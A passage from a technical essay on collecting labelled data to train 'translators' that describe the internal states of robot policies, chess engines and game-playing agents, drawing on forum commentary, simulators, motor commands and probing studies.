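| How good the move is | 8.0% | Yes, but the network's verdict may differ from the writer's |
| Other possible moves | 3.7% | Yes, though perhaps not the ones the writer considered |
| The plan behind the move | 31.2% | Only if the network has the same plan as the player |
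| The state of the game as a whole | 12.6% | In part, but not what the player felt about it |
| Players, tournaments, jokes and general advice | 29.9% | No |

Jhamtani and colleagues trained only on the first three categories because they thought the others were too varied for a model to reproduce. Zang, Yu and Wan also kept comments about plans and the state of the game in their follow-up, *Automated Chess Commentator Powered by Neural Chess Engine* (2019). They described the forum's language as "freewheeling" and dropped only the general comments, which mostly require knowledge from outside the game. Plans are among the most interesting things a commentary program can include, but they are a risk in a translator's training data, because a comment on what the player was trying to achieve becomes a label on the state of an engine that might have played a different move.

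Writers also attribute moods and motives to players. In the appendix to *Learning to Generate Move-by-Move Commentary for Chess Games*, one comment on a trade reads "He gets fed up and exchanges Queen for Rook". A translator trained on enough sentences like this would describe the engine as fed up. People also annotate their games afterwards, so a comment on move 12 may reflect how the game ended.

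Two players who comment on the same move often describe different aspects of it, and both can be right. The 2018 model's scores show this. On descriptions of moves, its best version scored 1.85 out of 100 on BLEU, which measures how many words and phrases an output shares with a reference text. Yet human judges found its descriptions about as correct and fluent as the players' own. The entropy H(p) of this text is large, so even an ideal translator would have a high loss, and a developer can't conclude from a high loss that the translator has failed to read the state.

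#### How good the comments are

Kim, Goh and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging the Gap between Expert and Language Models*, had five strong players rate comments on 50 moves. On a scale from 0 to 1, the forum comments scored 0.62 for correctness and 0.30 for completeness. The model that Jhamtani and colleagues had trained on the forum scored about the same for correctness (0.63) but half as high for completeness (0.15), and it used 9 words per comment instead of 16. A translator trained on the same text may well also leave out more than people do, since short and common statements are the easiest to predict.

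Later systems rely less on imitating the forum's comments. Kim and colleagues gave a language model an engine's evaluation of the move and a ranking of the chess concepts that the move affects most. The resulting comments scored 0.60 for correctness and 0.59 for completeness. All these scores concern what is true on the board, so a comment can be correct about a pinned knight even if the knight plays no part in the engine's choice of move.

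#### Narrated games

Forum comments treat each move separately. To collect longer explanations, Harini and colleagues built Agadmator-2K from a YouTube channel whose narrator talks through whole games. It covers 1,900 games in about 500 hours of video, or roughly 16 minutes per game. Speech recognition transcribes the narration, and a first alignment matches video times to the known list of moves. A language model then identifies the moves each passage refers to. The last step keeps only passages that mention moves in the exact order they were played, discarding narration that goes back or jumps ahead.

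That filter makes the alignment more reliable, but it can also remove useful comparisons. A narrator may return to an earlier position to explain why a different move would have lost, and such explanations are already rare in the forum comments. Narrators also say little about routine moves. Harini and colleagues note that human commentators ignore changes of 0.1 to 0.3 in the engine's evaluation, because the character of the position stays the same. The engine's state may reflect these small changes, but a translator trained on narration would rarely mention them. It would learn to present the game as a story with turning points, told by someone who usually knows how it ends.

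### Instructions in place of descriptions

Many robot datasets contain no descriptions, only the instruction that someone wrote before each episode. Using that instruction to describe every state that follows can produce wrong labels. For example, if the gripper misses the bowl and closes on air, the state is still labeled "put the bowl on the plate".

Instructions are also very repetitive. *MolmoAct2* (2026), a paper on a VLA, counts 104 distinct instructions over 39,350 episodes in one dataset, or about one for every 378 episodes. Such a label can carry at most log₂ 104, or about 6.7 bits of information, however many states the episode contains. The paper also reports labels that carry no information about the episode, such as "lerobot_test", which someone probably typed to check that the recording software worked. It uses a language model to write new labels.

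Even a specific and correct instruction may describe nothing that affects the policy's behaviour. *LangForce* (2026) compared an ordinary robot policy with one that was not given the instruction. The ordinary policy succeeded 47.8% of the time, and the other 44.6%. In most of these scenes, the image was apparently enough to work out what to do.

A standard inequality from information theory explains how this can happen. Let ℓ be the instruction, o the camera image and a the action:

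I(ℓ ; a | o) ≤ H(ℓ | o)

The left side measures how much the instruction reveals about the action to someone who already has the image. The right side measures how uncertain the instruction is to someone who has only the image. If every scene with a bowl and a plate comes with the same instruction, the right side is zero, so the left side is too, and the instruction adds nothing to the image that helps predict the action.

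A developer could also train a translator on the policy that never saw the instructions, using the instructions as descriptions. The translator could then detect a bowl and a plate in h and answer "put the bowl on the plate". It would be right almost every time, including on held-out episodes, even though the policy received no such request. The translator would be filling in the instruction, just as "red" was filled in for the bowls.

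An ordinary VLA presents the opposite problem, since it receives the instruction as an input and its state probably contains a copy. A translator that recites the instruction may therefore be reporting something that is in h. But Grant and colleagues showed experimentally that a policy can encode an instruction without following it, so the translator's answer is poor evidence of which task the arm is attempting.

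A better design records the same scene with several instructions. With two equally likely instructions per scene, H(ℓ | o) rises from zero to one bit, and a translator can no longer infer the instruction from the objects alone. Someone should also watch each episode and describe what happened, and the dataset should store that description separately from the instruction.

### Concepts that have no human name

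All of these methods rely on the assumption that people have words for what the policy represents. This assumption is safe for a state such as "the bowl is grasped", but doubtful when a policy has learned from experience no person has had, as game-playing engines do when they train against themselves.

In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) looked for unfamiliar concepts in AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself and became stronger than any person. They treated a concept as a direction in the network's internal state. To find one, they started from a position and compared a line of play that AlphaZero's search preferred with one that it rejected. They searched for a direction, using as few coordinates as possible, along which the states of the preferred line scored higher than those of the rejected line.

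This produced many candidate concepts, most of them useless, so the researchers applied two filters. The first tested whether a concept could be taught. The researchers trained an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that exemplified the concept, and kept the concept only if this student then chose the stronger version's moves more often in new positions of the same type. The second filter selected for novelty by keeping concepts that fitted states from AlphaZero's games better than states from human games.

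Four of the world's best grandmasters then tried to learn the remaining concepts in three rounds of roughly a dozen puzzles each. In the first round they solved puzzles without help. In the second they also saw AlphaZero's solutions, and in the third they solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. All four found more of AlphaZero's moves in the last round than in the first, with gains of 6 to 42 percentage points.

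The study is small, and since every player saw the solutions, there is no way to tell how much of the gain came from practice. If the result holds, it is a problem for translators, because AlphaZero's state contained usable ideas that top grandmasters did not apply at first and were unlikely to be able to name in a description. The grandmasters then learned from positions and moves, not from a verbal definition, and applying an idea is a different skill from explaining it to someone else.

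One could show annotators a set of positions in which a concept is strong, have them agree on a name, and use it in later descriptions. The name might fit only those examples, so it would need to be tested on new positions. Naming concepts is also easier in chess, which has a rich vocabulary and experts who have studied the game since childhood. Nobody has a comparable vocabulary for the quantities a network computes while controlling a robot gripper.

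### What better collection can repair

The captioning experiments by Kamath and colleagues suggest that giving annotators guidelines is the easiest way to improve their descriptions. For the bowl task, annotators could answer the same questions about every clip, such as whether the gripper is open, where it is relative to the bowl, whether the two are touching and what has changed since the previous clip. The descriptions would then include facts that people usually consider too obvious to mention. Annotators should be allowed to answer "cannot tell", because otherwise they will guess and the translator will learn to guess too.

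Guidelines can also control what annotators see. If the video stops at the step being described, annotators cannot describe a failure that hasn't happened yet. In the PixL2R experiments, a network with three views of the scene produced a more useful reward than one with a single view, in which objects can hide one another. Extra views would also help annotators and make their labels more accurate. But if the policy has only one camera, a label based on three may include something the policy could not have observed. For a translator, it seems better to show annotators exactly the images the policy received and to store any facts from other cameras as a separate kind of label.

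Several annotators per clip will notice more than one. If each of them mentions a fact with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of n annotators mentions it is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each annotator independently has a 10% chance of mentioning a fact, five annotators raise the chance that at least one mentions it to 41%. Extra annotators hardly help with facts that nobody thinks worth mentioning, so using several annotators works best in combination with guidelines.

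Having several people also makes it possible to measure agreement. The usual statistic, kappa, compares the observed agreement P_o with the agreement P_e that would arise by chance:

κ = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e)

Chance-corrected agreement is 0 at chance level and 1 when annotators agree perfectly. The five chess players in the study by Kim and colleagues reached 0.54 on whether a comment was correct and 0.24 on whether it was complete. A second annotator would probably catch an error such as the label "Open the door" on a video of a closing door. Second annotators are less useful for judging whether a description is complete, and a fixed list of questions works better for that. Annotators can also agree and all be wrong, for example when a bad camera angle misleads all of them.

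Annotators can propose questions about behavior they haven't seen, in the form "What would it do if ...?" Someone who has watched the arm pick up the bowl twenty times might ask what it would do if the bowl and a cup swapped places. They would probably predict that the arm follows the bowl. The developer should swap the objects, run the policy and record where the gripper goes, then base the label on that result rather than on the prediction. If the gripper goes to the bowl's old place, as it did for most of the VLAs in the tests by Zhang and colleagues, "The gripper will go to where the bowl usually stands" is a justified description, which no annotator could have been sure of from the successful runs.

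The same method can check reasons, for instance by changing the instruction instead of the scene. In chess, such a test only requires changing the position and rerunning the engine. On a physical robot, someone has to rearrange the table for every question, so annotators help mainly by picking the few questions worth the effort.

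## Generating descriptions from a simulator or a rulebook

A simulator stores the position of every object and a list of which surfaces touch, and it draws the policy's camera images from these numbers. A program can turn the same numbers into sentences. The Frogger players needed about a minute for each explanation, but a program can label every step of every episode with almost no extra work. For board games, a program can use the rules instead of a simulator to work out from the position alone which pieces are under attack.

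### From coordinates to a sentence

The procedure usually has five steps:

1. Run the policy in the simulator and save h at every step, together with the simulator's variables.
2. Turn the variables into predicates, which are statements about particular objects that are either true or false, such as near(gripper, bowl).
3. Insert the predicates into templates for sentences, or for questions and answers.
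4. Pair each text with the h recorded at the same step.
5. Select among the pairs so that no answer is much more common than the others.

Suppose that at step 80 the gripper is at (42, 10, 21) and the centre of the bowl is at (45, 14, 16), in centimetres from the robot's base. They are √(3² + 4² + 5²), or about 7 cm, apart. The developer has defined "near" as less than 10 cm, so near(gripper, bowl) is true. The simulator lists no contact between the fingers and the bowl, so touching(gripper, bowl) and grasped(bowl) are false. The templates give "The gripper is near the bowl. The gripper is not holding the bowl." A question template gives "Is the gripper near the bowl?" with the answer "Yes".

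The limit of 10 cm is arbitrary. With a limit of 5 cm, the same coordinates would produce "The gripper is not near the bowl." The label also depends on which part of the bowl the distance is measured to. The rim of a bowl 14 cm wide is 7 cm from its centre, so if distance is measured to the centre, the fingers could touch the rim without being "near" the bowl under the 5 cm limit. Any fixed limit also makes the label flip between two steps whose internal states are almost identical. A developer can leave distances between, say, 9 and 11 cm unlabelled, or include the distance in the sentence.

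If h encodes the distance, a translator can learn whatever cutoff for "near" the developer picks. Its correct answers therefore don't show that the policy itself divides distances into near and far.

Describing chess positions requires fewer arbitrary limits. If a white bishop is on g5, a black knight on f6 and the black queen on d8, with e7 empty, a program can produce "The bishop attacks the knight" from the rules alone. Bhaskar and colleagues also use facts of this kind in the questions that train QUEEN. Calling the knight "pinned" requires a further decision, because the rules allow it to move even though Black would lose the queen.

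Lu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Probing a Vision-Language-Action Model for Symbolic States*, built most of such a pipeline for OpenVLA but did not generate sentences. Their detector functions read the LIBERO simulator and mark 224 statements about objects and 12 about actions as true or false. Lu and colleagues recorded five successful episodes for each of ten tasks and trained linear classifiers to predict these true-or-false labels from each of 33 layers. The concept labels that Ahmed and colleagues attach to simulated frames also come from a simulator.

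Accuracy exceeded 90% in most layers, but Lu and colleagues warn that the classification task was too easy. Apart from two black bowls, every object started in the same place in all ten robot tasks. The robot always picked up one of the bowls and had to put it on the plate. A classifier could therefore get many answers right just by guessing what is usually true.

### Balancing the answers

Lu and colleagues removed statements that were true in fewer than 1% or more than 99% of frames and did no further balancing. A statement that is true in 95% of frames passes this filter, and a classifier that always answers "true" is 95% accurate on that statement.

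*CLEVR* (2016), an older dataset of questions about computer-generated pictures, has 90 families of questions, each with one program and about four wordings. The program computes the answer from a list of the objects in the picture and their relations. The generator then discards some questions with common answers until the answers within each family are roughly equally frequent.

Discarding pairs this way changes what the ideal translator learns. By Bayes' rule, its probability for an answer a is

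q(a | h) ∝ p(h | a) · p(a)

where p(a) is how often the answer occurs in the training set. In the earlier example of red and blue bowls, h does not encode colour, so p(h | a) is the same for both colours and the translator's probabilities copy the 90–10 split of the training set. Now keep every blue bowl and only one red bowl in nine. Both values of p(a) become 0.5, and so do the translator's probabilities. Its ignorance is now visible.

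This leaves a fifth of the original pairs, which matters little when a simulator can make more. A developer can also place more blue bowls in the scenes from the start. But if red bowls still appear mostly in kitchens, balancing each question separately is not enough, and the developer also needs to balance the colours within each type of room.

### Questions about a room

*Probing Emergent Semantics in Predictive Agents via Question Answering* (Das, Carnevale and colleagues, 2020) provided the first clear case of a translator trained on simulator answers. Its policies explored an L-shaped 3D room that held between 2 and 20 objects. The simulator gave each object one of 50 shapes, such as a chair or a teddy, and one of 10 colours, and placed it at random. At each of the 900 steps in an episode, the policy received a 96 × 72 pixel first-person image, so it never saw the whole room at once.

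The policy earned a point whenever it reached an object for the first time, and the points became available again once it had visited them all. Nothing in this task rewarded it for remembering what the objects looked like. Das and colleagues compared three versions, all built around an LSTM, a network that carries a memory from step to step:

- The plain LSTM learned only from the reward.
- CPC|A also learned to tell an encoding of a true future image from encodings of unrelated images.
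- SimCore also learned to generate the future images themselves, pixel by pixel.

The translator was a second LSTM that started from the policy's h, read the question and chose a one-word answer. Its gradients, the signals that adjust a network during training, never reached the policy, so the policy could not learn to store answers. For comparison, Das and colleagues trained a "question-only" version on blank images, to measure how often guessing from the question alone is right, and an "end-to-end" version in which the gradients did reach the policy.

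The nine templates yield 55,920 distinct question-answer pairs. The table shows seven of the templates, with the percentage of correct answers at the end of an episode.

| Question template | Distinct pairs | Question-only | LSTM | CPC\|A | SimCore | End-to-end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What shape is the (colour) object? | 500 | 4 | 4 | 6 | 72 | 96 |
| What is the color of the (shape)? | 500 | 10 | 10 | 8 | 81 | 81 |
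| Is there a (shape)? | 100 | 63 | 54 | 64 | 72 | 60 |
| How many (shape) are there? | 200 | 24 | 34 | 39 | 39 | 45 |
| How many (colour) objects are there? | 40 | 24 | 38 | 39 | 57 | 57 |
| What is the (colour) object near the (shape)? | 25,000 | 4 | 4 | 6 | 30 | 41 |
| What is the color of the (shape) near the (other shape)? | 24,500 | 9 | 9 | 10 | 59 | 72 |

The other two templates ask whether there are as many objects of one colour as of another (180 pairs), or of one shape as of another (4,900 pairs). SimCore scored 56% and 73% on these, but guessing from the question alone scored 49% and 70%. Over all nine templates, the averages were 29% for question-only, 31% for the LSTM, 32% for CPC|A, 60% for SimCore and 63% for end-to-end training.

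The LSTM policy had visited every object more than once and seen what it needed to answer questions about shape and colour, but its h was no more useful for answering them than a blank image. Giving the translator more computation steps, up to 12, improved the answers from SimCore's states but not from the LSTM's. The simulator's labels were true, but none of these translators could find the evidence for them in h, so a translator trained on such pairs can only learn to guess.

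Das and colleagues also tested whether SimCore's translator had only memorised combinations of colour and shape. They withheld some combinations from its training, which might include blue cars and green tables but no question whose answer was the blue table. Accuracy on the withheld combinations was lower than on the training ones but well above chance, which suggests that the translator could read colour and shape separately. They describe this as only circumstantial evidence that the policy itself represents them separately.

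The three policies ranked in the same order in a second simulated environment, a rectangular room with six objects. The questions were narrow, and the policies were tiny by current standards, each with a memory of two 256-unit layers. But the design is sound, and the question-only baseline in particular belongs in any later study.

### Labels for movements and events

A list of predicates describes a scene at one instant. For robots, later work also derives labels from how things move.

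*Bridging Frontier Reasoning and Robot Execution* (Kim, Trevithick and colleagues, 2026) labels short segments of demonstrations in RoboCasa 365, a collection of simulated kitchen tasks. The labels were made to train a policy to follow instructions, but they could also be used to train a translator. Rules divide 4,100 episodes into 27,113 segments of eight kinds: reach, grasp, lift, transport, lower, release, retract and shake.

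Each rule depends on thresholds like the one for "near". The arm counts as still if it moves less than 1.5 mm per frame. Otherwise it is lifting or lowering if at least half its motion is vertical, and transporting if not. A carrying segment must last at least 8 frames and cover at least 2 cm. A grasp or release must change the gap between the fingers by 4 mm overall; otherwise the program uses a fixed window around the event.

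The object's name also comes from the simulator, since task descriptions are unreliable about which object the arm is holding. In 55.1% of segments, the program identifies the object by its movement within the segment. In another 37.8%, the object barely moves, as during a grasp, so the program takes the name from an earlier or later part of the same grasp-to-release span. Widening the time window identifies the object in 4.2% more. The remaining 2.9% keep a name from the original task breakdown and are flagged accordingly. These segments mostly involve doors, drawers and similar fixtures, whose parts the simulator does not treat as freely moving objects. A language model then writes the sentences from the kind of movement and the object's name.

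Automatic checks found the gripper closing in 96.9% of grasp segments and opening in 93.3% of release segments. The researchers also reviewed 50 random segments and agreed with the object's name in 48. With a sample this small, the true rate of agreement could plausibly be anywhere from about 87% to 99%. The review covered only the object's identity, so it doesn't measure how often the sentences are wrong. It also could not test whether a policy's h contains what the sentences describe.

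Jin and colleagues connect labels to h more directly. They ranked the policy's internal features by how closely each one's activity followed events found in the gripper's path. Silencing the five best-matching features of OpenVLA's last layer, one at a time, lowered success from 68.0% to 48.8% on average. Silencing the features that were most active around the events, whatever the shape of their activity, lowered it only to 63.8%, and silencing random features had no effect.

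So the events correspond to something OpenVLA uses, and a developer could prefer event labels that have a matching feature. The method worked less well on π0.5. Silencing single features in its vision-language backbone had little effect, while silencing almost any highly ranked feature in its action expert made the robot fail, whether or not the feature followed events. Even in OpenVLA, silencing the features affected other tasks about as much as the task whose events had selected them. These features probably serve movements in general, so a phrase like "the gripper closes on the bowl" may be too specific to describe them.

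### The limits of a fixed vocabulary

A template-based translator can report only what someone listed in advance. The RoboCasa rules include shaking but not pouring, and their shake detector can miss tilting. If the robot tips a jug, the program may label the movement "transport", and generating more data with the same rules won't correct the translator's error.

Templates also limit which facts can occur together. *CLOSURE* (2019) tests models trained on CLEVR with questions that combine familiar parts in ways CLEVR's templates cannot produce, such as finding objects of the same size and comparing colours in one question. A translator could similarly learn "Is the bowl grasped?" and "Is the plate left of the cup?" and still fail on "Is the grasped object left of the cup?" Generating questions from small parts that combine freely, and holding back some combinations for testing, makes this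 failure easier to find.

Rewording the sentences with a language model makes the translator's language more varied but adds no new facts. "The gripper has hold of the bowl" and "The bowl is in the gripper's grasp" both come from the predicate grasped(bowl). Fluent wording can even hide how short the list of predicates is, because a reader will assume that a translator with a rich vocabulary would have mentioned it if the bowl were slipping.

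### Facts the policy could not have observed

The simulator's variables include facts that the policy may be unable to observe, such as the contents of closed drawers, the weight of objects and the position of a cup behind a box. Suppose a bowl is in a closed left drawer in 70% of the training episodes and in a closed right drawer in the rest, and the labels always give the correct drawer. If nothing in h distinguishes the two cases, the translator learns to answer "left" every time and is correct in 70% of episodes. An engineer may wrongly conclude that h encodes the bowl's location.

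#### Leaving out what was hidden

The simplest remedy is to label only what the policy could observe. A simulator can render the policy's camera view with each object in its own flat colour, and a program can then count each object's visible pixels. If an object covers fewer than, say, 50 pixels, the program drops every statement about it.

Whether a fact is observable depends on the policy. For OpenVLA, only the current image counts, while a policy with memory, like those of Das and colleagues, can also use anything seen earlier in the episode. Joint readings and the instruction are inputs too, so a fact that follows from them is observable even if no camera shows it. The filter should not be too strict, because a policy may well infer the far side of a bowl from the near side.

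#### Labelling what an ideal observer would believe

If the descriptions omit hidden objects, the translator has nothing to report about them, even though "the bowl is in one of the two drawers" would be useful and justified. A developer can produce such labels by working out what a perfect reasoner could conclude from the policy's inputs.

*CLEVR-POC* (2024) shows how to do this for pictures. It removes an object from a complete scene and asks about one of the object's properties. A logic program then lists every value the property could have, given the incomplete scene and the rules that all scenes in that environment obey. For a robot, a developer could place the hidden bowl in many positions, render each scene and keep those that match what the policy saw. The ideal observer's belief that the bowl is on the left is the proportion of the remaining scenes in which it is there.

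A short calculation shows what such labels change. Let s be the fact in question and o everything the policy has observed. Because h depends on the world only through o,

p(s | h) = Σ p(o | h) · p(s | o)

The last term is the ideal observer's belief. An ideal translator trained on the truth therefore gives each answer the probability an ideal observer would give it, averaged over all the observations that could have led to h. In the drawer example, it gives 0.7 to "left". Training it on the observer's beliefs instead would lead to the same probabilities with less noise.

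The benefit comes from putting the belief into words. A translator trained on the label "The bowl is in one of the drawers, more likely the left" learns to produce that sentence instead of just "left".

However, a policy may forget much of what an ideal observer would remember. In the experiments by Das and colleagues, an ideal observer would have known the colour of every object in the room, but the LSTM policy's state showed no sign of these colours. Labels based on an ideal observer's beliefs set an upper limit on what the policy can represent, but within that limit the translator can still add information that the policy's state lacks.

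#### Allowing "unknown"

A simpler version replaces the probabilities with three values, marking each predicate as true, false or unknown. The program has to keep these values distinct all the way through to the description. *From Pixels to Predicates* (2025), which uses a vision-language model to judge predicates for robot planning, lets the model output "unknown" but then treats it as "false". This may be acceptable for a planner, but in a translator's training set it would turn "no camera shows whether the drawer holds a bowl" into "the drawer holds no bowl".

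The label "unknown" can be correct given the evidence and still fail to describe the policy. When a bowl is hidden, the policy may move the arm toward the bowl's usual drawer, much as the arm in LIBERO-PRO reached for the missing bottle. Labeling the bowl's location "unknown" would then hide the assumption that drives the arm.

### True labels for mistaken states

Restricting labels to observable facts does not prevent them from substituting the true state for the policy's representation of it. A policy can represent a bowl as being in the wrong position even when the bowl is in full view, and the simulator's label will still give the true position.

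One predicate in Lu and colleagues' labels, should-move-towards, illustrates this problem. The detector derives it from the task, and it becomes true of the plate once the robot has grasped the bowl. In successful episodes, the only kind they recorded, the arm goes to the plate, so the label also describes the policy well. In a failed episode the arm might head for the cup instead, and a classifier trained on these labels could still label the plate as the target.

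Their interface shows the predicted statements next to the camera image so that an operator can check whether OpenVLA's representation matches the environment. But the classifiers were trained to match the environment, so agreement between the statements and the image is weak evidence about OpenVLA. A classifier that corrects for the policy's mistakes would increase that agreement.

A simulator can create states in which the policy's information differs from the truth. For instance, a developer can move the bowl but keep sending the policy the old image. The simulator's variables then contain the new position, while the policy state h can reflect only the old one. Labelling such states with the position in the image teaches the translator to follow the policy's inputs. This labelling does not help when the image is correct but h represents it wrongly, because the simulator does not record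 what h represents. Evidence about that has to come from the policy's actions or from experiments on h.

### Rules on real robots

A physical robot has no list of true object positions, but it measures its own joints. *Action Intent as a Bridge* (Xia, Ma and colleagues, 2026) uses these measurements to label recorded robot movements. A program subtracts the gripper's position at one step from its position a few steps later and finds the axis with the largest change. It then writes "move left", "move up" or one of four other directions. If the gripper's opening changes markedly, the program writes "grasp" or "release".

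Xia and colleagues count these labels as 100% correct because they follow from precise coordinates, but the labels are correct only in the sense that the rule defines the right answer. If the gripper moves 3.0 cm to the left and 2.9 cm up, the label is "move left". If it had moved 2 mm further up, the label would have been "move up". Either label describes only part of a diagonal movement.

The paper's test of a model trained to predict the labels shows this effect. On 10,000 unseen trajectories, the model's predicted direction matched the rule's label 72.6% of the time, but when people judged whether 200 predictions made sense, they accepted 85.5%. Much of the apparent error seems to come from the rule. A translator would face the same problem, and a developer could reduce it by naming both directions whenever the two largest changes are close in size.

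The rule for grasping has a different weakness, since a gripper's opening also changes when it closes on air. "The gripper closed" would be safer. To justify "the gripper grasped the bowl", the program needs further evidence, such as the fingers stopping before they met and the bowl then rising with the hand.

On their physical robot, Ahmed and colleagues combine evidence from the arm's movement, sensors in the hand's joints, and object outlines that a vision model finds in the camera images. A person who checked the labels on 30 demonstrations found no errors, and the number of completed sub-goals matched the operator's count on every attempt. Part of this accuracy comes from leaving doubtful labels blank, so uncertain moments around a contact are likely to be under-represented. An audit for a translator should therefore also report how many labels are blank and include plenty of failed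 attempts, in which an object is more likely to slip or be half hidden behind the hand.

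## Labelling states by what the policy does next

In an episode's log, only the motor command comes from the policy itself, which computed it from the state h. If that command closes the gripper, the label "the gripper will close" is correct even when the bowl is 4 cm away. A developer can also label a state with what the policy does many steps later, or change the state and record how the behaviour changes.

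### From a motor command to a sentence

A command for an arm is a short list of numbers, usually three for the change in position, three for rotation and one for the gripper. Suppose the command after h moves the hand 0.1 cm forward, 0.2 cm left and 1.8 cm down, and closes the gripper. A program that ignores movements under 0.5 cm writes "The arm will move down and the gripper will close."

*RT-H* (2024) applies a rule of this kind to nine dimensions of movement, two of them for the robot's base. Simple phrases such as "move arm up and right" and "close gripper" combine into more than 2,500 descriptions. More detailed phrases, such as "move arm forward slowly" instead of "move arm forward", specify the action more precisely but are harder to predict.

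*Atomic Motion Coordinate for Language-Steerable and Force-Responsive Manipulation* (2026) uses thirteen labels for each arm, twelve for directions of movement or rotation and one for holding still. When two directions dominate, as in a diagonal reach, the arm gets both labels, each with a weight. The labels are computed from the arm's measured geometry, never from the text of the task. A translator's training labels also need to be kept separate from the task text. "The gripper will grasp the bowl" does not meet this requirement, because nothing in the command sent to the arm refers to a bowl.

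These rules describe how the arm moved, which can differ from what the policy commanded. For example, an arm already pressing on the table may receive the command "down" and stay where it is. Labels used to train a translator should therefore come from the command.

"About to close the gripper" also needs a time limit. A developer could apply this label when the gripper is open and the policy commands it to close within the next ten steps, or half a second at 20 steps a second. This is easier with policies that compute several actions at once, because the label can come from the planned actions, even those the policy replaces before the robot carries them out. If the policy samples its actions from a probability distribution, a single sample is a noisy label. When the probability of closing is 0.7, "The gripper will probably close" is more accurate than a label based on either outcome.

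Commands also change rarely. If the gripper command changes twice in 200 steps, a translator that always predicts no change is right about 99% of the time, so a test should score the states just before a change separately.

The argument that such labels avoid substitution follows from the formula for the ideal translator, in which the source's view v is now the action a. If h contains everything that the rest of the network uses, and the policy always picks its most likely action, then a is a fixed function of h, written g(h), and

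p(d | h) = p(d | g(h))

The true condition of the world does not appear in this formula, so the translator has nothing to guess or correct. A translator that reads only some of the vectors in a layer loses part of this guarantee, because information about the action may reach the output through the others. For an action k steps later, the guarantee fails altogether:

p(aₜ₊ₖ | hₜ) = Σ p(o | hₜ) · p(aₜ₊ₖ | hₜ, o)

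Here o stands for everything the policy observes in between, and the translator has to estimate it.

### A chess network's preferred move

Harini and colleagues begin LLAMIA's training with pairs of this type. For each position, the chess network Lc0 assigns a probability to every legal move, and the label is the most probable one. The language model stays frozen, and only the projector, which produces the 32 vectors z, learns. It minimises

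L = −E[ log p(m | z, question) ]

where m is the preferred move. In play, Lc0 normally searches through future positions before it moves, which raises its rating from about 2,810 to about 3,300. The labels leave the search out, so they come from the same single pass through the network as the state.

The paper is inconsistent about where the positions come from. Its main text describes games the engine played against itself, while its appendix describes 5 million positions from games on the website Lichess between players rated 1,200 or higher. The appendix also lists four kinds of question for this stage: the evaluation, the best continuation, the legal moves and a brief description of the position. Legal moves depend only on the board, so those pairs teach the projector to pass on the position and not the engine's preference.

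In the second stage, reinforcement learning adjusts the projector and the language model together on six tasks, such as predicting the move a player of a given strength would make. Harini and colleagues trained a comparison system, LLAMIA-Verb, in the same way, except that it receives the engine's output only as text listing the leading moves with their probabilities and evaluations. LLAMIA receives both this text and the 32 vectors. The table gives the results for the largest versions of both systems, which have 14 billion parameters each.

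| Task | Measure | Text only | Text and vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict a person's move in ordinary games | % correct | 45 | 53 |
| Predict a person's move in unusual games | % correct | 39 | 49 |
| Rank puzzles by difficulty | Rank correlation | 0.45 | 0.71 |
| Rank puzzles by how interesting people find them | Rank correlation | 0.08 | 0.52 |
| Explain a move | BLEU-2, out of 100 | 33.2 | 45.8 |
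| Comment on a whole game | Language-model judge, 0 to 1 | 0.40 | 0.75 |

LLAMIA with 4 billion parameters beat the text-only system on all six measures, even though that system used a bigger language model with 14 billion parameters.

Further controls suggest that the gain comes from the engine's state. When the researchers removed the text and kept the vectors, the scores hardly changed. When they swapped 8 of the 32 vectors with vectors from other examples during training, the correlation for interesting puzzles fell from 0.52 to 0.38. Filling the 32 places with a different network's encoding of the board gave a correlation of only 0.08, so better access to the position doesn't explain the result.

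The experiment by Harini and colleagues supports the claim that a summary of about 150 tokens listing the leading moves loses information about an engine's state. They conclude more broadly that putting the state into words loses information, but they did not test a much longer text with every move's probability and the features of the position. The information is also hard to extract from the vector. A small network trained directly on the same layer reached correlations of −0.07 for interesting puzzles and 0.15 for difficulty, so the language model must contribute a good deal to LLAMIA's scores.

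The same loss occurs in training pairs. If a position has 30 legal moves, the name of the preferred move carries at most log₂ 30 (about 4.9) bits, and a translator trained only on such labels would omit almost everything else in h. A developer can add the move's probability, the second choice and the network's evaluation to the label. These also come from the network's own output, so they do not increase the risk of substitution.

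In a small study, 12 skilled players read commentary on 15 positions and estimated who was winning. In complex positions, their estimates correlated with a strong engine's evaluation at 0.69 when they read LLAMIA's comments and at 0.28 when they read the text-only system's. In simple positions the correlations were nearly equal, at 0.82 and 0.79. LLAMIA's comments evidently helped people judge the board. The study didn't test whether the comments described what Lc0 had computed, and the second stage of training didn't reward this.

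### Behaviour further ahead

If h contains a plan, "the arm will carry the bowl to the plate" would be a more useful description than the next command. In *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Chung, Niekum and Krueger (2024) tested how well agents' internal states predict their behaviour in Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets. They trained networks on 50,000 recorded steps to predict an agent's next five actions, and counted a prediction as correct only if all five were right.

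MuZero searches through possible futures before each move. The predictor was 40% accurate for MuZero when given only the current board and action, and 87% accurate when it also received the line of play that MuZero had explored most. That line is already a readable list of moves and predicted positions, so it needed no translation. DRC and IMPALA do not search explicitly, so the predictor could use only their hidden activations, which improved accuracy moderately.

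Chung and colleagues suggest that the smaller gains may arise because the activations contain plans, or only because they represent the board in a form that is easier to learn from. The same ambiguity applies to a translator that correctly predicts the arm's path. The 40% baseline is what a predictor can achieve from the situation alone.

They also painted one empty square blue and asked whether the agent would stand on it within five steps. The colour had no effect on the game, and the activations of DRC and IMPALA did not improve these predictions, probably because the agents ignored it. Labels for such an event correctly describe the agent's behaviour, but a translator trained on them would still have to guess whether the event will happen.

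The best predictions for DRC and IMPALA came from running the agent forward in a learned copy of the game. When the copy was accurate, this did better than even MuZero's plans. A developer who only wants to know what an arm will do may therefore be better off simulating it than translating its state.

#### Evidence of a plan

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked directly for plans in a DRC agent. They ran the agent for 3,000 episodes and labelled every square of the board at every step with what happened there later. One label gave the direction in which the agent would next push a box off the square, or "never" if it would not. Another gave the direction from which the agent would next step onto the square. These labels convert easily into sentences like "The agent will push the box on this square to the left."

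The researchers then trained linear classifiers to predict the labels from the 32 numbers that a layer stores for each square. Each classifier had only 160 parameters, too few to work out a route across the board. These classifiers did far better than ones trained on the raw board, which suggests that the agent had computed the route itself.

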